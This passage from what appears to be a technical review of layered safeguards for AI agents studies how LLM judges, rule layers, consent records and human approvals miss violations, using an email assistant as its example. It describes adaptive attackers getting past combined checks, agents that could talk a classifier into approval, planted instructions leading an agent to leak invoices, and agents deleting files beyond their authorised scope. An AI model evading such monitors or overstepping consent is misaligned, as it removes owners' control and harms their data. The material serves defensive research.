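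Yang also did not establish that the rule layer and the judges miss violations independently. If they did, the odds ratio would be close to 1, meaning that the odds of one check missing a violation are about the same whether or not the other missed it. After seeing earlier results but before the final data collection, Yang decided to count a pair of checks as independent only if the whole plausible range for its odds ratio lay between 0.5 and 2. No pair met this criterion after a correction for running several tests. For the rule layer and GPT-5.5, the range was 0.31 to 10.02.

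The rule layer passed a looser test when paired with each of four judges, but so did a pair of judges that clearly missed the same violations. Yang therefore rejected the test as evidence of independence. The rule layer and Opus jointly missed only seven violations, so their true joint miss rate could plausibly be from about 0.5 to 2.6 per cent.

Another collection gives more reason for caution. Yang ran the rule layer and three judges on 558 pieces of risky code from a different research team, and every check missed most of them. On a scale where 0 means two checks' misses overlap completely and 1 means they are independent, the rule layer paired with a judge scored 0.43 to 0.49, and two judges paired together scored 0.11 to 0.19. The rule layer's misses overlapped less with a judge's than another judge's did, but they were still only about halfway to independence.

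The two kinds of pair still differed when Yang collected the Claude verdicts again with fixed, mostly older model versions. Pairs of judges scored 1.20 to 1.37 layers, and pairs with the rule layer scored 1.88 to 2.18. The individual miss rates changed much more. Sonnet 5 had missed 95 violations, while Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 but raised 76 false alarms on 379 permitted actions, compared with 4 for Sonnet 5.

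Designers may not know when such a change happens. In the main collection, Opus 4.8 answered 50 of the 112 batches that Yang sent to Opus 5, and for 36 of those the only sign was a log field naming the model. A designer who measures a pair of checks once and relies on the result could later be running a different pair.

Yang's rule layer looked for dangerous patterns in the same text that the judges read, whereas the consent check the email assistant needs would look up the owner's approval in a separate record. Because it would use different evidence, the consent check should miss fewer of the same violations as the judges, but Yang didn't test this kind of check.

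### Whether an escalation counts as a catch

GPT-5.5 escalated 47 of the 560 violations, far more than any other check. Counting these as catches assumes that a person will step in, while counting them as misses assumes that nobody will. Yang reports five conclusions that reversed with this choice, although some changed only in degree:

- The miss rate of GPT-5.5 rose from 1.4 to 9.8 per cent when escalations counted as misses, so the most accurate judge became an ordinary one.
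- Its correlation with the Claude judges rose from between 0.15 and 0.25 to at least 0.33, so it no longer seemed to have unusually different weaknesses.
- On the largest collection, the advantage of pairs with the rule layer over pairs of judges became statistically significant in all 12 comparisons, instead of 6.
- As a fourth judge, GPT-5.5 caught 13 additional violations instead of 21.
- The apparent benefit of mixing companies fell by about half.

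In every case, counting escalations as catches made GPT-5.5 look better. For the email assistant, counting them this way is reasonable if an escalation stops the deletion until the owner has read the list and answered, but not if the assistant goes ahead after an hour without a reply or the owner approves every request without looking. Designers comparing checks should therefore decide what happens after an escalation before they count the misses.

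### Three ways to ask whether safeguards overlap

The overlap between safeguards also depends on what the tester holds fixed. Alotaibi and Ahmed studied seven safeguards meant to stop a chatbot from helping with harmful requests. One was a guard model, a separate language model that classifies requests and answers. The others included text filters, detectors that read the chatbot's internal activity, and an added instruction to refuse. An automated attack program repeatedly reworded 100 harmful requests to try to get them past the safeguards.

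Alotaibi and Ahmed distinguish three quantities that are easy to confuse. For the email assistant, they correspond to these questions:

- Can a stranger get the same forbidden deletion past each check, using a different message for each?
- Does the same message get past both checks?
- How often does a stranger succeed against the whole assistant, with all its checks running?

The answer to one of these questions doesn't determine the answers to the others. For example, a stranger might be able to defeat each check separately without having a single message that defeats both.

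To get a baseline for the first quantity, Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the opponent repeatedly against the chatbot with no safeguards. Separate runs succeeded on much the same requests, with an average correlation of 0.62. The correlations between safeguards ranged from 0.49 to 0.65, excluding the guard model, which blocked almost everything. No pair was clearly above the baseline, so the overlap between safeguards could have come from the requests and the opponent just as well as from shared weaknesses.

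Most of the overlap came from differences between the requests. After Alotaibi and Ahmed adjusted for how easily each request succeeded against the unprotected chatbot, the average correlation fell by 71 per cent, from 0.585 to 0.171. This fits Eckhardt and Lee's explanation that some cases are hard for every system. On a second chatbot that refused more readily, the same adjustment removed only 34 per cent, and the baseline varied too much between runs to be useful.

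To measure the second quantity, they gave every safeguard the same 800 reworded requests. Two safeguards had a correlation of 1, but only because neither blocked anything. Testers can avoid this mistake by including the unprotected system in the comparison. A check whose results match those of the unprotected system adds nothing, so its correlation with other checks is little evidence of how different their methods are.

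### The whole system behaves differently from its parts

To study the third quantity, Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked the complete system. They ran six safeguards without the guard model, because it did nearly all the blocking and would have hidden any effect of the others. Tests of each safeguard separately had suggested that 47 per cent of attempts would get past all six. The actual figure was 57 per cent, compared with 65 per cent for the best of the six alone. Combining them helped, but less than half as much as the separate tests had suggested.

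Separate tests also greatly underestimated false refusals, in which the system refuses a harmless request. When Alotaibi and Ahmed tested the seven safeguards one at a time, at least one caused a refusal for 60 of 100 harmless requests. The complete system refused 83, slightly more than the 81 they would have expected if the safeguards had refused independently.

No safeguard on its own had refused the additional 23 requests. These refusals arose because some safeguards change how a request is processed rather than simply blocking it. One adds an instruction to the chatbot's prompt, and another runs altered copies of the request and takes a majority vote. Together, such changes can produce refusals that neither causes alone. Something similar could happen in the email assistant if a warning in the proposal stage's prompt made the model describe every action hesitantly, and the judge at the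 veto stage treated the hesitation as a sign that consent was missing.

These figures come from two small chatbots released in 2023 and one set of harmful requests, so the effects may differ in size in other systems. But the experiment is a good reason to test the assembled email assistant instead of calculating its performance from tests of each check, especially if one check can change what another receives.

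### Opponents who adapt

Yang used a fixed set of actions, and nobody rewrote them after seeing which ones the checks caught, so the joint miss rate of 1.3 per cent applies only to those actions. Yang notes that an opponent who looks for actions that both checks miss could succeed more often.

Testing with one adapting opponent isn't enough either. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment, the guard model let through 3 per cent of the first opponent's attempts. A second opponent, which worked differently and tried about a thirtieth as many wordings, got 19 per cent past it. The safeguard that looked by far the best against one opponent was also the one whose results changed most when the opponent changed. Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude that anyone measuring how different safeguards are should name the opponent they used.

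A stranger who finds one message that gets past both of the email assistant's checks can keep sending it. The joint miss rate for that message may be close to 100 per cent, however low the rate was in tests.

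## Whether a check can tell that consent was given

The same deletion can be permitted or forbidden depending on the owner's decision, so a check for consent can't rely on the command alone, as a check for dangerous commands often can. It also needs information about who agreed, to what, and whether the agreement still holds.

### The same action with and without permission

*Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI checks can tell permitted actions from forbidden ones when the actions are identical. It uses 50 scenarios, involving refunds and file deliveries for example, each with four versions that differ only in the evidence of permission. Two versions allow the action and two do not, for instance because someone withdrew permission. A check that judges only the action gives the same verdict on all four versions, so it is wrong on two of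 them.

Qwen3Guard, a model built to recognise unsafe content, let through nearly every action in the 160 test cases, including all 80 permitted ones and 72 of the 80 forbidden ones. Two other models made no errors, so a language model can apply rules about permission if it is given the policy, the request and the evidence. Even then, some cases are debatable. Three security experts independently labelled all 200 versions and disagreed on 14.

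Even an excellent model can only guess whether consent was given if it has no evidence of authorisation. *SudoBench* (2026) tested models on pairs of requests, one permitted and one forbidden, which looked identical unless the model had information about authorisation. Without that information, models carried out both requests in 55 per cent of pairs, neither in 34 per cent, and only the permitted request in 6 per cent. Models did better with the information but still refused some permitted requests, sometimes just because the data was sensitive.

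### What consent consists of

Apeiron, Dell'Anna and colleagues (2025), in *Model and Mechanisms of Consent for Responsible Autonomy*, presented at the AAMAS conference on autonomous agents, set out what a system would have to keep track of. They represent a consent as five items:

⟨G, R, N, g, t⟩

G gives the consent, R receives it, t is the action, g is R's stated goal for the action, and N is the set of terms they have agreed on. In the email assistant example, the owner (G) allows the assistant (R) to delete certain messages (t) to free up storage (g).

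The terms include an authorisation, which applies while one condition holds and another does not:

c = c_det ∧ ¬c_exp

Here c_det activates the permission and c_exp ends it. The owner might allow the deletion once a backup has finished (c_det), but only until Friday (c_exp). The terms normally also commit the receiver to achieving the stated goal. If the assistant moves the messages to a trash folder where they still take up space, it has broken the agreement even though it touched only the messages she approved.

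If any of the five items changes, it is a different consent. Permission to delete old newsletters doesn't cover forwarding them, deleting other messages, or letting a different company's assistant do the job. Apeiron and colleagues illustrate this with Facebook's photo-tagging feature, which allegedly stored biometric data from people's faces without consent. In their model, letting Facebook scan a photo to suggest a name doesn't also allow it to store that data.

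Consent also requires an act, so an owner who would privately be glad to have the newsletters gone has not consented. Once given, consent doesn't weaken over time. A parent who lends a child the car still consents after falling asleep. Consent ends when it expires unused, either side withdraws, both sides have kept the terms, or one side has broken them.

To decide whether it needs consent, an agent first finds out who owns the thing it wants to use. If the agent owns it or already has permission, it can go ahead. Otherwise it has to ask the owner. This procedure assumes that the agent can reliably look up both the owner and any existing permission, and looking up permission is the hard part. It also assumes that each thing has one owner, but a couple may share a mailbox. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) also raises the problem of bystanders, who never dealt with the agent but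 are affected by its actions. Apeiron and colleagues have not yet implemented their model or tested it with users.

### A consent record for the email assistant

Suppose the assistant shows the owner a list of 400 old messages. She unticks 12 receipts and approves deleting the other 388. The consent record could then contain this entry:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Giver | The mailbox owner, signed in on her phone |
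| Receiver | The email assistant |
| Action | Permanent deletion |
| Targets | The identifiers of the 388 messages |
| Goal | Free up storage |
| Condition | She has not starred any of them since approving |
| Duration | 15 minutes, for one use |
| Status | Active |
| Evidence | Her tap on the confirmation screen and the list it displayed |

Several of these fields follow UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a set of lecture slides on approvals for AI agents. The slides recommend tying an approval to one exact effect, never to a goal. Their sample approval lasts 15 minutes and works only once. It contains a digest, a short code calculated from the full details of the action. If any detail changes, so does the digest. The program recalculates the digest just before acting and stops if it doesn't match.

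The 15-minute limit is much stricter than the AAMAS model, in which the owner's consent would last until she ended it. As a safety measure, it reduces the time in which circumstances can change unnoticed, but the assistant may have to ask again about something she still wants.

If the owner withdraws her approval, the program should keep the old entry and add a new one that cancels it. She can then find out whether a deletion last month had her approval when it ran. *Anumati* (2026), a proposed consent format for agents that deal with each other, similarly links its records in a chain to preserve what an agent had agreed to at the time of each action.

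The record has to be outside the model's conversation so that compaction can't remove it, as it apparently removed Yue's instruction. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*, part of the manual for its coding agent Claude Code, warns users that compaction can also remove limits they state in conversation, and recommends a stored rule for a lasting guarantee.

Only the code behind the confirmation screen should be able to add an approval. The assistant can use a remark such as "the old newsletters can go" to prepare a list of messages, but the remark doesn't count as approval until the owner confirms them.

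### Missing, unclear and withdrawn consent

At the proposal stage, the assistant reads the record to learn what it already has permission to do. If no entry covers the deletion, it can still search for old messages and work out how much space each takes up, provided the owner has let it read them. It then proposes a request for approval. The selection stage removes every candidate that needs an entry and has none, but keeps the request.

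The veto stage compares the identifiers in the finished command with those in the entry, and checks the entry's duration and status at that moment. If the command would delete all 400 messages but the entry covers only 388, the veto stage has to block the whole command. The assistant can then propose deleting only those 388. When the deletion runs, the program marks the entry as used.

An unclear remark should count as missing consent, but the assistant shouldn't respond to every case of missing consent in the same way. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for agents that handle email and documents. It returns one of three verdicts: allowed, violation, or unknown when evidence is missing. An unclear remark gives the email assistant a good reason to ask the owner what she meant, but if she withdrew her approval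 a minute ago, asking again would just pester her.

If she doesn't answer, the deletion has to wait. The UT Austin slides warn against ever treating an unavailable person as having given permission. During an overnight wait, her mailbox might fill up and reject new messages, so the assistant should ask early.

### A classifier that misread permission

A designer could let an LLM judge fill the gaps by reading the conversation and deciding what the owner meant. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, describes such a judge. In auto mode, a classifier built on a language model replaces most of the permission requests Claude Code would otherwise send its user.

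In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. In one example, a user asked Claude to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the classifier took this as consent to a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. In other cases, the classifier treated the user's earlier approval of a similar action as approval for the new one. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change that did more good than harm.

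The finding may rest on few cases. Anthropic's test set contained only 52 real actions that went beyond what users wanted, so a miss rate of 17 per cent means about nine misses. But the mistake is easy to imagine in an inbox, where a check might treat an owner's approval to delete one shop's newsletters as approval to delete another's.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removes the explanations because the agent could use them to talk the classifier into a bad decision, for example by writing that the user had implicitly approved the action earlier. Anthropic also removes the results of the agent's searches and commands, since attackers hide instructions in them.

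Anthropic found that the classifier did worse on actions that went beyond the user's wishes when its input also included the explanations and results. When its input was only the commands, it missed the fewest violations but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

A judge that can't see the results or look up the messages can't tell newsletters from receipts if the assistant's command contains only 388 message identifiers.

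### Limits that nobody stated

The classifier in Anthropic's examples read too much into what the user had said. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that users often don't state the limits of what they authorize at all, which is a more basic problem.

They gave 128 tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files, to Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Qwen Code. The products' own checkers approved 54, 93 and 80 per cent of the actions that went beyond the permitted scope. They also blocked between 10 and 37 per cent of the permitted actions, so there was no statistically significant evidence that they could tell the two apart. (The first figure is based on only 24 actions.)

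Of the 143 actions that went too far, 132 broke limits that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had looked up. In one task, a user asked the agent to delete old files from a range of tickets, and it tried to delete another person's files. The checker can still be faulted even though the request didn't mention ownership, because the consent rule doesn't treat silence as permission and the other person hadn't agreed to the deletion.

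Stronger models didn't reliably catch more violations. They missed slightly more in Codex and Qwen Code. In Claude Code, misses fell from 10 to 1 out of 24, but only because the stronger model refused to answer and the product treats a refusal as a block.

Stating the limits worked much better. Yang and colleagues added a short statement to each request, for example that the agent could delete only files in a certain environment that belonged to a certain user and project. On the same recorded actions, misses fell from 67 to 8 per cent for Claude Code, from 80 to 20 for Qwen Code, and from 92 to between 20 and 26 for Codex. False alarms also fell. When the agents repeated the tasks with these statements, they proposed no forbidden actions in 384 runs, so stating the limits also helps at the proposal stage.

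These statements came from the benchmark's answer key and were therefore complete and correct. Nobody has tested what happens if they are partly wrong. The benchmark's requests were also deliberately ambiguous, so the miss rates may be lower in ordinary use.

Even when the limits were stated, the checkers needed facts about the targets. In a test that used the same procedure for ten model settings, they missed 60 per cent of forbidden cancellations when they had only a job's identifier, and 4 per cent when they had the results of the agent's earlier searches. This is an argument against Anthropic's decision to withhold those results. A designer of the email assistant could compromise by having ordinary code fetch each message's sender address and date from the mail server. The judge would then have facts about the messages without reading text that a stranger wrote.

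The last error was letting other considerations outweigh missing consent. In one run with the limits stated, Codex's checker rated 76 of 84 forbidden actions as poorly authorised, then approved 16 of them anyway. In explaining 15 of those approvals, it mentioned that the effects were small, limited or reversible. A check like this might let the assistant move 400 messages to the trash without asking, because the owner could restore them.

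### How well people check

If software can't tell whether the owner agreed, it can ask her, but this works only if she reads the question. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports a study of 1,053 paid testers who worked on coding tasks and approved or rejected the agent's commands. Once in each session, the researchers replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command.

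The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6 per cent), while the auto mode classifier blocked 937 (89 per cent). The testers' rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. This decline is approval fatigue, in which people who answer many requests stop examining them. The classifier's rate didn't change with the length of the session.

The study also gives a rare measure of how much a person adds to an automated check. The classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, but it missed 116 others. The testers blocked 6 of those, so the two together would have missed 110. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed about 100 of the same commands, which is close to the actual number. The testers added little mainly because they approved almost everything.

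The setting was artificial because the testers were not working on their own projects and the dangerous commands never ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. People might be more careful with their own files, or less careful when nobody is watching. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, which it published to justify making auto mode the default.

The 89 per cent doesn't measure how well the classifier recognises consent either, because the commands were clearly dangerous. Deleting old newsletters, by contrast, looks harmless whether or not the owner agreed to it. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, where the problem was missing permission, Claude Code's checker blocked fewer than half of the forbidden actions.

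Evidence from outside Anthropic also points to fatigue. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate for this code rose by 14.5 percentage points and they left fewer detailed comments. Their approval rate for code written by people fell over the same period. Some reviewers may have learned which agents to trust, but the drop in detailed comments suggests they were also looking less closely.

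In *Let the Agent Do It?*, a survey of 115 software practitioners by Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), about a third of those who answered said they skim permission requests, and a third said they had become less careful over time. Salerno and colleagues therefore advise against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference. If the owner has approved ten deletions in a row, the assistant shouldn't add a permanent approval to the record, because she may have stopped reading the requests after the third one.

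People did much better in an experiment closer to the email assistant. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated day of email, calendar and travel tasks. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to approve every action blocked about 60 per cent of these seven. It probably helped that the descriptions were in plain language, there were few requests, and unwanted actions were common.

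Yan also let one group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. Participants in this group blocked only about 40 per cent of the unwanted actions. They chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions they were asked about. Some of them joined after random assignment had ended, so the comparison is not fully randomised.

It is also debatable whether these approvals were failures. One unwanted action was to permanently delete an old work timesheet, and 12 of the 34 people asked to approve each action allowed it. The original request didn't cover the deletion, but someone who read the description and agreed to it has consented. The consent rule is broken only if they approved the deletion without understanding it, and the number of approvals doesn't show how often that happened.

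### Asking once about a plan

Users of Claude Code reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents for approval, but only 3 per cent of single permission requests, according to Anthropic. They evidently pay more attention to plans. The two figures can't be compared directly as measures of safety, though, because most single requests are for harmless commands and a user may reject a plan just because it is poor. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists reviewing plans before execution as one alternative to approving each action.

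More approval requests can make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches this conclusion from a model of a reviewer who tires, not from a study of people. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 user reports about agents and found that human review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had turned on automatic approval, some because they faced hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files.

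One good question from the email assistant may therefore work better than 400 small ones. The assistant could ask the owner for permission to permanently delete 400 messages from six senders, and tell her that this would free 1.3 gigabytes and that 12 of the messages look like receipts. She can then think about the deletion as a whole and change the list.

The approval must cover the action that the assistant takes. If a user approves a plan to "tidy up old newsletters" and the assistant chooses the messages afterwards, she has approved only a goal, and the veto stage has no list of approved messages to compare with the delete command. The assistant should choose the messages first, show her the list, and store the message identifiers in the approval record. If it later tries to delete a message that isn't on the list, it needs a new approval.

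Some plans can't be this exact in advance. The owner might want every newsletter from one shop deleted a month after it arrives. The record could store a rule that code can evaluate, specifying the sender, the minimum age and an end date. But that rule would also cover the shop's receipts. Showing her which existing messages match would let her see this before she approves the rule.

Checking the final command against a plan can also miss harm that builds up over several steps. Hossain and colleagues describe a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoices into a file. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the action are both allowed, so the violation can be detected only from the file's history.

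The proposed solution is an approval screen that quotes the user's original limit, shows the exact action, and explains how earlier steps led to it. The information comes from a recorder that the agent can't influence. In a test with 80 volunteers, people approved 55 per cent of forbidden actions with an ordinary request and 24 per cent with the new screen. With a plain log of the same facts, they approved 32.5 per cent, but the difference between the log and the new screen could be due to chance. People took 33 seconds with the new screen, compared with 16 with the ordinary request, and approved slightly fewer legitimate actions. These drawbacks are acceptable if the assistant asks for approval once a week, but probably not if it asks every minute.

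### Three stages and one wrong record

Using a shared record keeps the three stages consistent, but an error in that record affects all of them. Suppose a bug in the confirmation screen stores all 400 identifiers, including those of the 12 receipts that the owner unticked. The proposal and selection stages both allow the deletion because the record contains an approval for it, and the veto stage allows the command because it matches the entry exactly. The assistant then deletes the receipts even though all three checks worked as designed.

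Let w be the share of violations for which the record wrongly contains an approval. Suppose each stage also misses a share m of the other violations through its own errors, and that these errors are independent. With k stages, the joint miss rate is:

w + (1 − w)mᵏ

Suppose the record wrongly shows consent for 1 per cent of violations (w), and each stage independently misses 5 per cent of the rest (m). One stage then misses 5.95 per cent of violations, three stages miss 1.01 per cent, and a hundred stages would still miss 1 per cent. Extra stages remove nearly all the errors made in reading the record, but none of the errors in the record itself. Halving w would cut the three-stage miss rate to 0.51 per cent.

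Claude Code has a shared source of this kind, a file of project instructions. According to Anthropic's manual, the agent and the classifier both read this file, so a rule such as "never force push" guides both. A mistake in the file could also mislead both. The classifier doesn't read some of its settings from files inside the project, because a stranger's code could then come with settings that give it permissions. The email assistant's record needs similar protection from anything that arrives by email.

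Protection against outsiders doesn't help if the entry was wrong from the start. To catch a wrong entry, a check needs evidence that doesn't come from the record. The assistant could send the owner's phone a short notice of each large approval and wait an hour before deleting anything. She would spot any listed receipts that she had unticked, as long as the notices were rare enough for her to read them.

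## How several checks must be combined to keep a veto

The email assistant can break the consent rule even when its consent record is correct and all three of its checks work. This can happen if its software combines the checks' verdicts badly, changes the action after the checks have approved it, or waits too long before carrying it out.

### Adding up scores

A simple way to combine three checks is to have each give an action 1 point for approval or 0 for a veto, then add up the points. If the assistant carries out every action that scores at least 2, two approvals override a veto. For example, the checks at the proposal and selection stages might accept a vague remark as consent to a deletion, which would then go ahead even though the veto stage found no consent. A threshold of 2.5 prevents this, because an action with a veto can score at most 2.

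Besanson (2026), in *One Gate Is Not Enough*, gives the general condition for checks with different weights. Each check's score, from 0 to 1, counts in proportion to its weight, and the system allows an action if the total reaches a threshold τ. If one check scores the action 0, the total can't exceed the combined weight of the others. So it is possible for a vetoed action to pass exactly when:

τ ≤ total weight − smallest weight

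For three checks of weight 1, the right-hand side is 2, so a threshold of 2.5 preserves every veto and a threshold of 2 does not.

Suppose the consent check has a weight of 5, a check for prompt injection has 3, and a daily limit on deletions has 1. If an action needs a score of at least 5 to pass, failing the consent check always blocks it, because the other two checks add up to only 4. But an action that exceeds the daily limit can still score 8 and pass. To preserve all three vetoes, the threshold has to be above 8.

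Such a threshold is easy to break by accident. If a designer adds a fourth check of weight 1 to the three equal ones and leaves the threshold at 2.5, the system becomes less safe, because an action with one veto can score 3 and pass. Intermediate scores also cause false alarms. With only three checks, an action that gets 0.8 from each scores 2.4, so the assistant refuses it although no check vetoed it.

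Escalations are another weak point because approvals can outvote them. Besanson's scoring gives an escalation 0.25 because it is less severe than a block. With three equally weighted checks and a threshold of 2.2, two approvals can't outvote a block, but two approvals and an escalation add up to 2.25, which passes the threshold. The assistant would then delete the messages without waiting for the owner's answer.

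### Taking the strictest verdict

A safer method is to apply the strictest verdict that any check returns, so that one block stops the action however many other checks approve it. Besanson ranks five verdicts from mildest to strictest: allow, allow with corrected data, allow in a reduced form, escalate, and block.

If no check alters the action, the combined verdict doesn't depend on the order of the checks or on whether one runs twice. Adding a check can never make the system more permissive, because the new verdict either leaves the strictest one unchanged or replaces it with a stricter one. A weighted sum with a fixed threshold doesn't guarantee this, as the fourth check showed.

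Besanson compared the two methods on all 125 combinations of verdicts that three checks can return. At least one check blocks or escalates in 98 of them. The strictest-verdict rule stops all 98 by definition, while the weighted score let through up to 48, depending on the weights and threshold. Giving all the weight to one check is enough to let 48 through, so that figure is an extreme case, not an estimate for a sensible design.

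The strictest-verdict rule preserves a veto from any check, but it can't produce one when every check misses the error. In a simulation of a purchasing agent, Besanson planted two kinds of plausible but wrong prices that none of the three checks could detect, and the combined system missed them too.

### The Right-to-Act protocol

Lavi (2026), in *The Pre-Action Legitimacy Gap in AI Systems*, proposes a similar rule, the Right-to-Act protocol. A designer lists the conditions C₁ to Cₙ that an action a must meet, and each gets the value 1 if it holds and 0 if it doesn't. The decision is then:

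allow a if C₁(a) = C₂(a) = … = Cₙ(a) = 1; otherwise do not act

Not acting can mean waiting, asking for information or escalating to a person. Lavi's example is a platform whose AI proposes to suspend a user's account. Automated flags, a resemblance to known abuse, earlier suspicious activity and high model confidence all support suspension, so a system using a weighted score would approve it. But nobody has verified the context, and the activity might come from a hijacked device. Under the protocol, that one failed condition stops the suspension, and the platform has to investigate or refer the case to a person.

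For the email assistant, the conditions would be those in the consent record. Suppose it is about to archive 40 newsletters. If the owner required a backup first, the assistant waits for the backup to finish. If her approval covers only 35 of the messages, it asks her about the other five.

Lavi also argues that no choice of weights can give a scoring system a veto unless it becomes an explicit system of hard constraints. The proof assumes that the other scores can reach the threshold when one condition fails, but Besanson's result shows that this isn't always true. With three equal checks and a threshold of 2.5, the other two can't reach it. One could reply that such a score is just a hard constraint written as a sum. Explicit constraints are still better because they keep working when someone adds a condition.

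The protocol doesn't specify which conditions to require or how to establish that they hold, and Lavi reports no test of the protocol. Lavi also places the decision before the usual validation steps. If one of those steps changes the action, the conditions may no longer hold when the action runs.

### When a check returns no verdict

The strictest-verdict rule also needs a policy for checks that crash, take too long or never start. Claude Code lets users add their own checks, called hooks, which run before the agent's commands. If the hooks disagree, a denial overrides a request to ask the user, which overrides an approval. But according to Anthropic, a hook that fails or times out doesn't normally block the command, which continues to the usual permission checks. A mistyped file name can therefore disable a hook. Users can turn on a setting that blocks the command whenever a hook fails.

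The policy language Cedar has a similar gap. According to *Cedar* (2024), it denies every request that no policy permits, and a policy that forbids a request always overrides one that permits it. But *How We Built Cedar* (2024) explains that Cedar ignores any policy that produces an error. Suppose one policy permits the email assistant to delete messages and another forbids deletion without consent. If the second produces an error, Cedar ignores the veto and allows the deletion. A designer can avoid this by writing a single policy that permits deletion only with consent. If that policy produces an error, no policy permits the deletion, so Cedar denies it.

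An empty list of checks can't veto anything. Besanson's rule lets an action go ahead if no check has judged it, and a rule that every condition must hold is also trivially satisfied when there are no conditions. In *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes*, Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026) therefore require at least one condition for every action they cover. They also say the system should refuse an action if it can't complete a required check.

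### When a later stage changes the action

Suppose the owner has agreed to archive 40 newsletters, and every check approves the command. A storage component then changes "archive" to "delete" because archived messages still take up space, or a component that groups messages by sender adds 12 receipts to the list. In both cases, the command has changed since the checks approved it, so their approvals no longer apply.

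The same thing can happen when a check corrects an action instead of blocking it. The purchasing agent in Besanson's simulation had authority, budget and data quality checks. The data check could replace an outdated price with a trusted one. One order appeared to be worth 31.06, below the spending limit of 35.54, but at the corrected price it was worth 40.02. In one run of 10,164 decisions, a system that ran the checks only on the original orders approved 239 that exceeded the limit once corrected. Besanson chose limits between the original and corrected values, so this number doesn't indicate how often the problem would occur in practice.

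The remedy is to make all the corrections first, then run every check again on the final action and apply the strictest verdict. With this procedure, no order broke a limit in any of the 30 runs.

Besanson's guarantee depends on seven assumptions. Each check gives the same verdict whenever the action, the evidence and the check's stored data are the same. The number of corrections is limited, repeating a correction has no further effect, and corrected data pass the check that corrected them. The system recalculates everything that depends on a correction, such as an order's total value, and runs every check on the final action. Finally, nothing relevant changes between those checks and execution.

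A rule layer meets the first assumption, but an LLM judge may not. The last assumption is a problem for any consent check, because the owner can change her mind at any moment.

The sequence of corrections can matter too. In the simulation, a budget check could reduce an order's quantity until it was affordable. Besanson ran the budget check and the price correction in both sequences on 243 combinations of quantities, prices and budgets, and the results differed in 86. In one case, the agent wanted 10 units at a recorded price of 5, but the true price was 10 and the budget was 60. When the program corrected the price first, the budget check cut the order to 5 units, worth 50. When the budget check ran first, it left the quantity at 10 because the order came to 50 at the recorded price. The price correction then raised the order's value to 100, which was over the budget.

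A final budget check would stop the order worth 100, so safety doesn't have to depend on the sequence of corrections. The sequence does affect whether the system finds a permitted action. For the email assistant, one component might remove receipts from the list while another adds every message from the same senders. If the removal runs last, the assistant has a list it can use, but if the addition runs last, the receipts return and the veto stage has to block the command.

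Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many computers, separates components that change a request from those that only check it. According to Kubernetes' *Admission Webhook Good Practices*, all changes finish before checking begins. The changes have no stable order, so the guide recommends that running the whole set again should change nothing further. Otherwise, one component could keep adding a label that another keeps removing. The guide also recommends letting a request through when a component that changes requests fails, as long as a later check covers the request's final state.

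Claude Code can end a cycle of rewrites and reviews. When a user's hook rewrites a command after Anthropic's server has reviewed it, Claude Code in some cases denies the rewritten command and lets the agent submit it for a new review. If the agent submits exactly that command, the hook can still block it, but Claude Code discards any further rewrite, so the command that runs is the one the server reviewed.

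The email assistant can use the same division. Its proposal and selection stages may change an action as often as needed, but the veto stage can only allow, block or escalate it. Checks also shouldn't make changes of their own while evaluating an action. Anthropic warns that when one hook denies a command, the others still run to completion. A check that moved messages into a review folder would therefore move them even if another check blocked the action.

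Corrections can also spread earlier mistakes. In Besanson's simulation, the data check took replacement prices from records it had already approved. Some of those records contained errors it couldn't detect, so an average of 14.7 corrections per run used a bad price. Requiring three consistent records in a row before trusting a price cut the average to 0.2. The email assistant could make a similar mistake if it listed every sender in a previously approved deletion as a newsletter publisher and used that list to "correct" later requests.

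### Between the check and the action

Even if nothing alters the command, the owner may withdraw her consent or the messages may change after the last check. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) examined 66 office, banking, travel and messaging tasks for AI agents. In 56 of them, the agent had to read something and later act as if it hadn't changed. When Lilienthal and Hong combined the two steps into one tool, the average delay between them fell from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds, mainly because the model no longer had to interpret the first result before taking the second step. The shorter delay makes a change between the steps much less likely, but doesn't rule it out.

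To remove the gap, the mail service must check consent and delete the messages in one indivisible step, during which the consent record can't change. A withdrawal then either takes effect before the check and blocks the deletion, or takes effect after the deletion, too late to stop it. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) calls this commit-time authorization.

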